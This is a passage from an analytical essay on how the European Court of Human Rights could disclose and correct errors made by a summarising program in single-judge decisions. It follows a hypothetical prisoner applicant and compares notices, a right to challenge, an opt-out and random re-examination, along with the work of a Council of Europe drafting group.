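Suppose that a program summarises Andrei's application, leaves out the beating and recommends rejecting his complaint about the cell as late. A lawyer and a single judge both approve. The letter from the Registry could include this notice:

> A computer program summarised your application and suggested that the Court reject it as late. The summary listed one complaint, that your cell was overcrowded for eight months. A Registry lawyer compared the summary with your form and documents. The judge accepted the program's suggestion.

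The first and last sentences roughly meet Fikfak and Helfer's minimum. With only those two sentences, Andrei would know that a program had been involved and might blame it for his defeat, but he would have no way to tell whether it had made a mistake.

The second sentence is much more useful, because Andrei can see at once that the beating is missing. He can do this without legal training, as long as he remembers what he wrote. The sentence would help less if the program had listed both complaints but described one of them wrongly. If the summary read that guards had "used force during an incident", he might not realise that the program had made the beating sound lawful.

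The third sentence could mislead Andrei. If the Registry's software printed it in every letter, it would be false whenever the lawyer had not compared the documents. The software should therefore add it only after the lawyer has recorded which pages they checked. Even then, Andrei would read an assurance that someone had compared the documents right after a sentence showing that the comparison had failed.

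Adding the notice would take little work, since the single-judge module already produces a letter in the applicant's language. But the Court also uses this letter to tell him that he cannot appeal, so he would learn that it had overlooked his most serious complaint only after the case was over.

Andrei would benefit more from seeing the summary before anyone decided. The online form could display it as soon as he submitted his application and ask whether anything important was missing. He could add the beating in a minute, and the Registry lawyer would then see his correction. For paper applications, the Registry would have to post the summary and wait for a reply, which could add weeks. The Registry could limit this step to files the program had recommended for rejection. Some prisoners would not reply, and the Court should not treat their silence as agreement.

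### The limits of finality

Andrei cannot reverse a single judge's final rejection by sending the same complaint again. Article 35 of the Convention bars an application that is substantially the same as one the Court has already examined, unless it contains relevant new information. The infirmary record would not count as new if he had attached it to his first application.

The Rules of Court allow a party to request the revision of a judgment within six months of discovering a decisive fact that the Court did not know when it gave judgment and that the party could not reasonably have known. This procedure suits a case in which a government hid a document, but it hardly suits an error by a summarising program, since Andrei knew about the beating and the Court had it in the file. He could argue that the new fact was the judges' reliance on a faulty summary, but he would need a notice to find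 that out, and the Court might well reply that this fact concerned its own work, not his case. The procedure also applies only to judgments, and a single judge's rejection is a decision.

In *Harkins v. the United Kingdom* (2017), the Grand Chamber confirmed that the Court can also reopen a rejected case in very exceptional circumstances, if it made a manifest error about the facts or the admissibility requirements. Counting a deadline from the wrong date or failing to examine a complaint might qualify. But the Convention does not mention this power, so an applicant without a specialist lawyer is unlikely to know about it.

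Chamber judgments are easier to correct, because the parties can request a referral to the Grand Chamber. If Andrei learned from a notice that the judges had worked from a summary that left out the infirmary's dates, he could explain the error in his request.

### Challenge, opt-out and random re-examination

Fikfak expects flawed decisions made with AI to lead to calls for redress, including in cases that are already final. She told the meeting that some scholars already argue for a right to challenge a decision made by or with the help of software, while others argue for a right to have a human decide from the start, which would let applicants opt out. She warned that either right would require courts to run several tracks for reviewing claims, which would use up much of the time that automation was supposed to save.

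Whether this would happen depends on how many people used these rights. Suppose a program saved half an hour of reading on each of the 27,488 decisions that single judges made in 2025, or about 13,700 hours in total. If re-examining a challenged file took an hour and half of the applicants challenged the result, re-examination would use up all the time saved. If challenges were free and unlimited, losing applicants would have little reason not to bring one, so the share could easily reach half.

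Opting out would be cheaper, because each applicant who did so would cost the Court only the half hour it would otherwise have saved. The program would still save time unless nearly everyone opted out or it was very expensive to run two procedures side by side. Fikfak's warning therefore seems stronger against a right to challenge than against a right to opt out. The following table assumes that a fifth of applicants use each right, and compares this with the random re-examination of 1% of files:

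| | Cost to the Court | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Right to challenge** | About 5,500 hours | Applicants who notice a mistake and respond in time |
| **Right to opt out** | About 2,750 hours of lost savings, plus the cost of two procedures | Applicants who object to the software in advance |
| **Random re-examination** | About 275 hours | A few applicants directly, and others if the Court corrects the faults it finds |

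An opt-out gives people control, which matters to those who think that a human should answer them. But Andrei would have to choose before he knew whether the program would help or harm him, and lawyers and judges also make mistakes without the program. If the human track were slower, he might have to wait an extra year, and many prisoners would feel unable to wait that long. A side benefit of the opt-out is that some lawyers would keep practising how to read a file from the beginning.

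Random re-examination requires nothing from applicants, so it treats a prisoner without a lawyer the same as a company with five lawyers, but 99 out of 100 applicants get no individual check. If about 1,000 rejections a year were wrong, it would correct ten. A right to challenge would correct about 200 if applicants with good and bad cases used it equally often. Both methods would then take about 27 hours of reading for each corrected mistake. A right to challenge would be more efficient only if people with good cases used it more often than others. They probably would if they had lawyers or received a useful notice, but perhaps not if they received only a standardised decision in English.

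A narrower right could keep most of the benefit and take less staff time. The Court could let applicants report a complaint or document that it had overlooked, and require them to identify the page where it appears. A lawyer who had not worked on the file could check most of these reports in about ten minutes each, so 5,500 of them would take a little over 900 hours. Some applicants would use the procedure only because they disagreed with the judge, and it would not help them.

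The Court could probably introduce the narrow procedure without amending the Convention, as an organised way of using the power it confirmed in *Harkins*, but it would have to use that power in less exceptional cases than it does now. A general appeal against single-judge decisions would contradict Article 27 and need the states' agreement. Of these options, the narrow procedure combined with random re-examination seems to offer the most benefit for the work involved, because the procedure helps applicants who can see a mistake, while re-examination also finds mistakes that no applicant could see.

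### The lawyers' demands

Pettiti, who represents the French bars, did not oppose new technology. He judged a tool by whether it makes it easier to reach a judge and improves the procedure, or creates excessive formalities and inequality between applicants. He wanted tools based on automation, AI or neural translation to be used in judicial settings only with effective human supervision, sufficient documentation and a record of what the tool did. These conditions go further than the Court's guidelines, which cover only what the Court calls artificial intelligence.

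He treated confidentiality as a condition for introducing any tool. The Court would have to control where it stored the data, prevent others from reusing it and protect communications from interception or surveillance. Confidentiality matters more in Strasbourg than in most courts because the applicant's opponent is always a state. If Andrei names a prisoner who saw the beating, a leak could endanger that witness.

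Pettiti also wanted lawyers to take part in designing, evaluating and improving the Court's tools, with test environments available before any large-scale launch. He suggested that bar associations share some of the costs to help small firms keep up. He accepted that lawyers, for their part, should explain to clients how they use AI, obtain consent where necessary and remain solely responsible for what they submit.

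In his written presentation, he does not ask for a notice in each case or a right to challenge assisted decisions. Lawyers may have less need of these because they know the file and can contact the Registry through its secure platform. A prisoner who applies without a lawyer depends much more on what the Court chooses to tell him.

### The Council of Europe drafting group

The member states are themselves examining the Court's use of technology. At a Strasbourg conference in June 2025, a Registry official, a judge, Fikfak and a lawyer spoke on a panel devoted to the subject, according to the proceedings, the Council of Europe's *The system of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025). The states' Steering Committee for Human Rights then set up a drafting group on this subject and on new trends in the Court's cases. The May 2026 meeting at which Fikfak, Pettiti and Ryngielewicz spoke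 was the group's first.

The Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the deadline for both pieces of work. The Council's undated page *Use of new technologies by the ECtHR and new tendencies in litigation* gives 31 December 2026, but a notice from September 2026 repeats the 2027 deadline. The group chose Isabelle Niedlispacher, who represents the Belgian government before the Court, to prepare the text on technology.

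Most of the national delegates at the first meeting worked for ministries or represented their governments before the Court. They know its procedures well, but usually from the respondent's side. The observers included the association of European bars and the network of national human rights institutions. The group's terms commit it to working with civil society, and it would be useful to include organisations that represent prisoners and other applicants who seldom have a lawyer.

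The group has since moved on to a draft. Its list of documents includes Niedlispacher's text and a compilation of comments on it (Council of Europe, 2026). The Council of Europe's *Drafting Group on the use of new technologies by the ECtHR* (2026) lists the draft on the agenda for the second meeting, in Warsaw. According to the Council of Europe's website, that meeting took place from 13 to 15 October 2026, and the Steering Committee was due to meet from 1 to 3 December.

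A report from this group would not bind the Court, which runs its own Registry. But the states pay for the Court's software through its budget, and only they can amend the Convention to create a general right of appeal. The online form and the automated parts of the Gateway may already be in use when the states finish the report, which could limit its influence.
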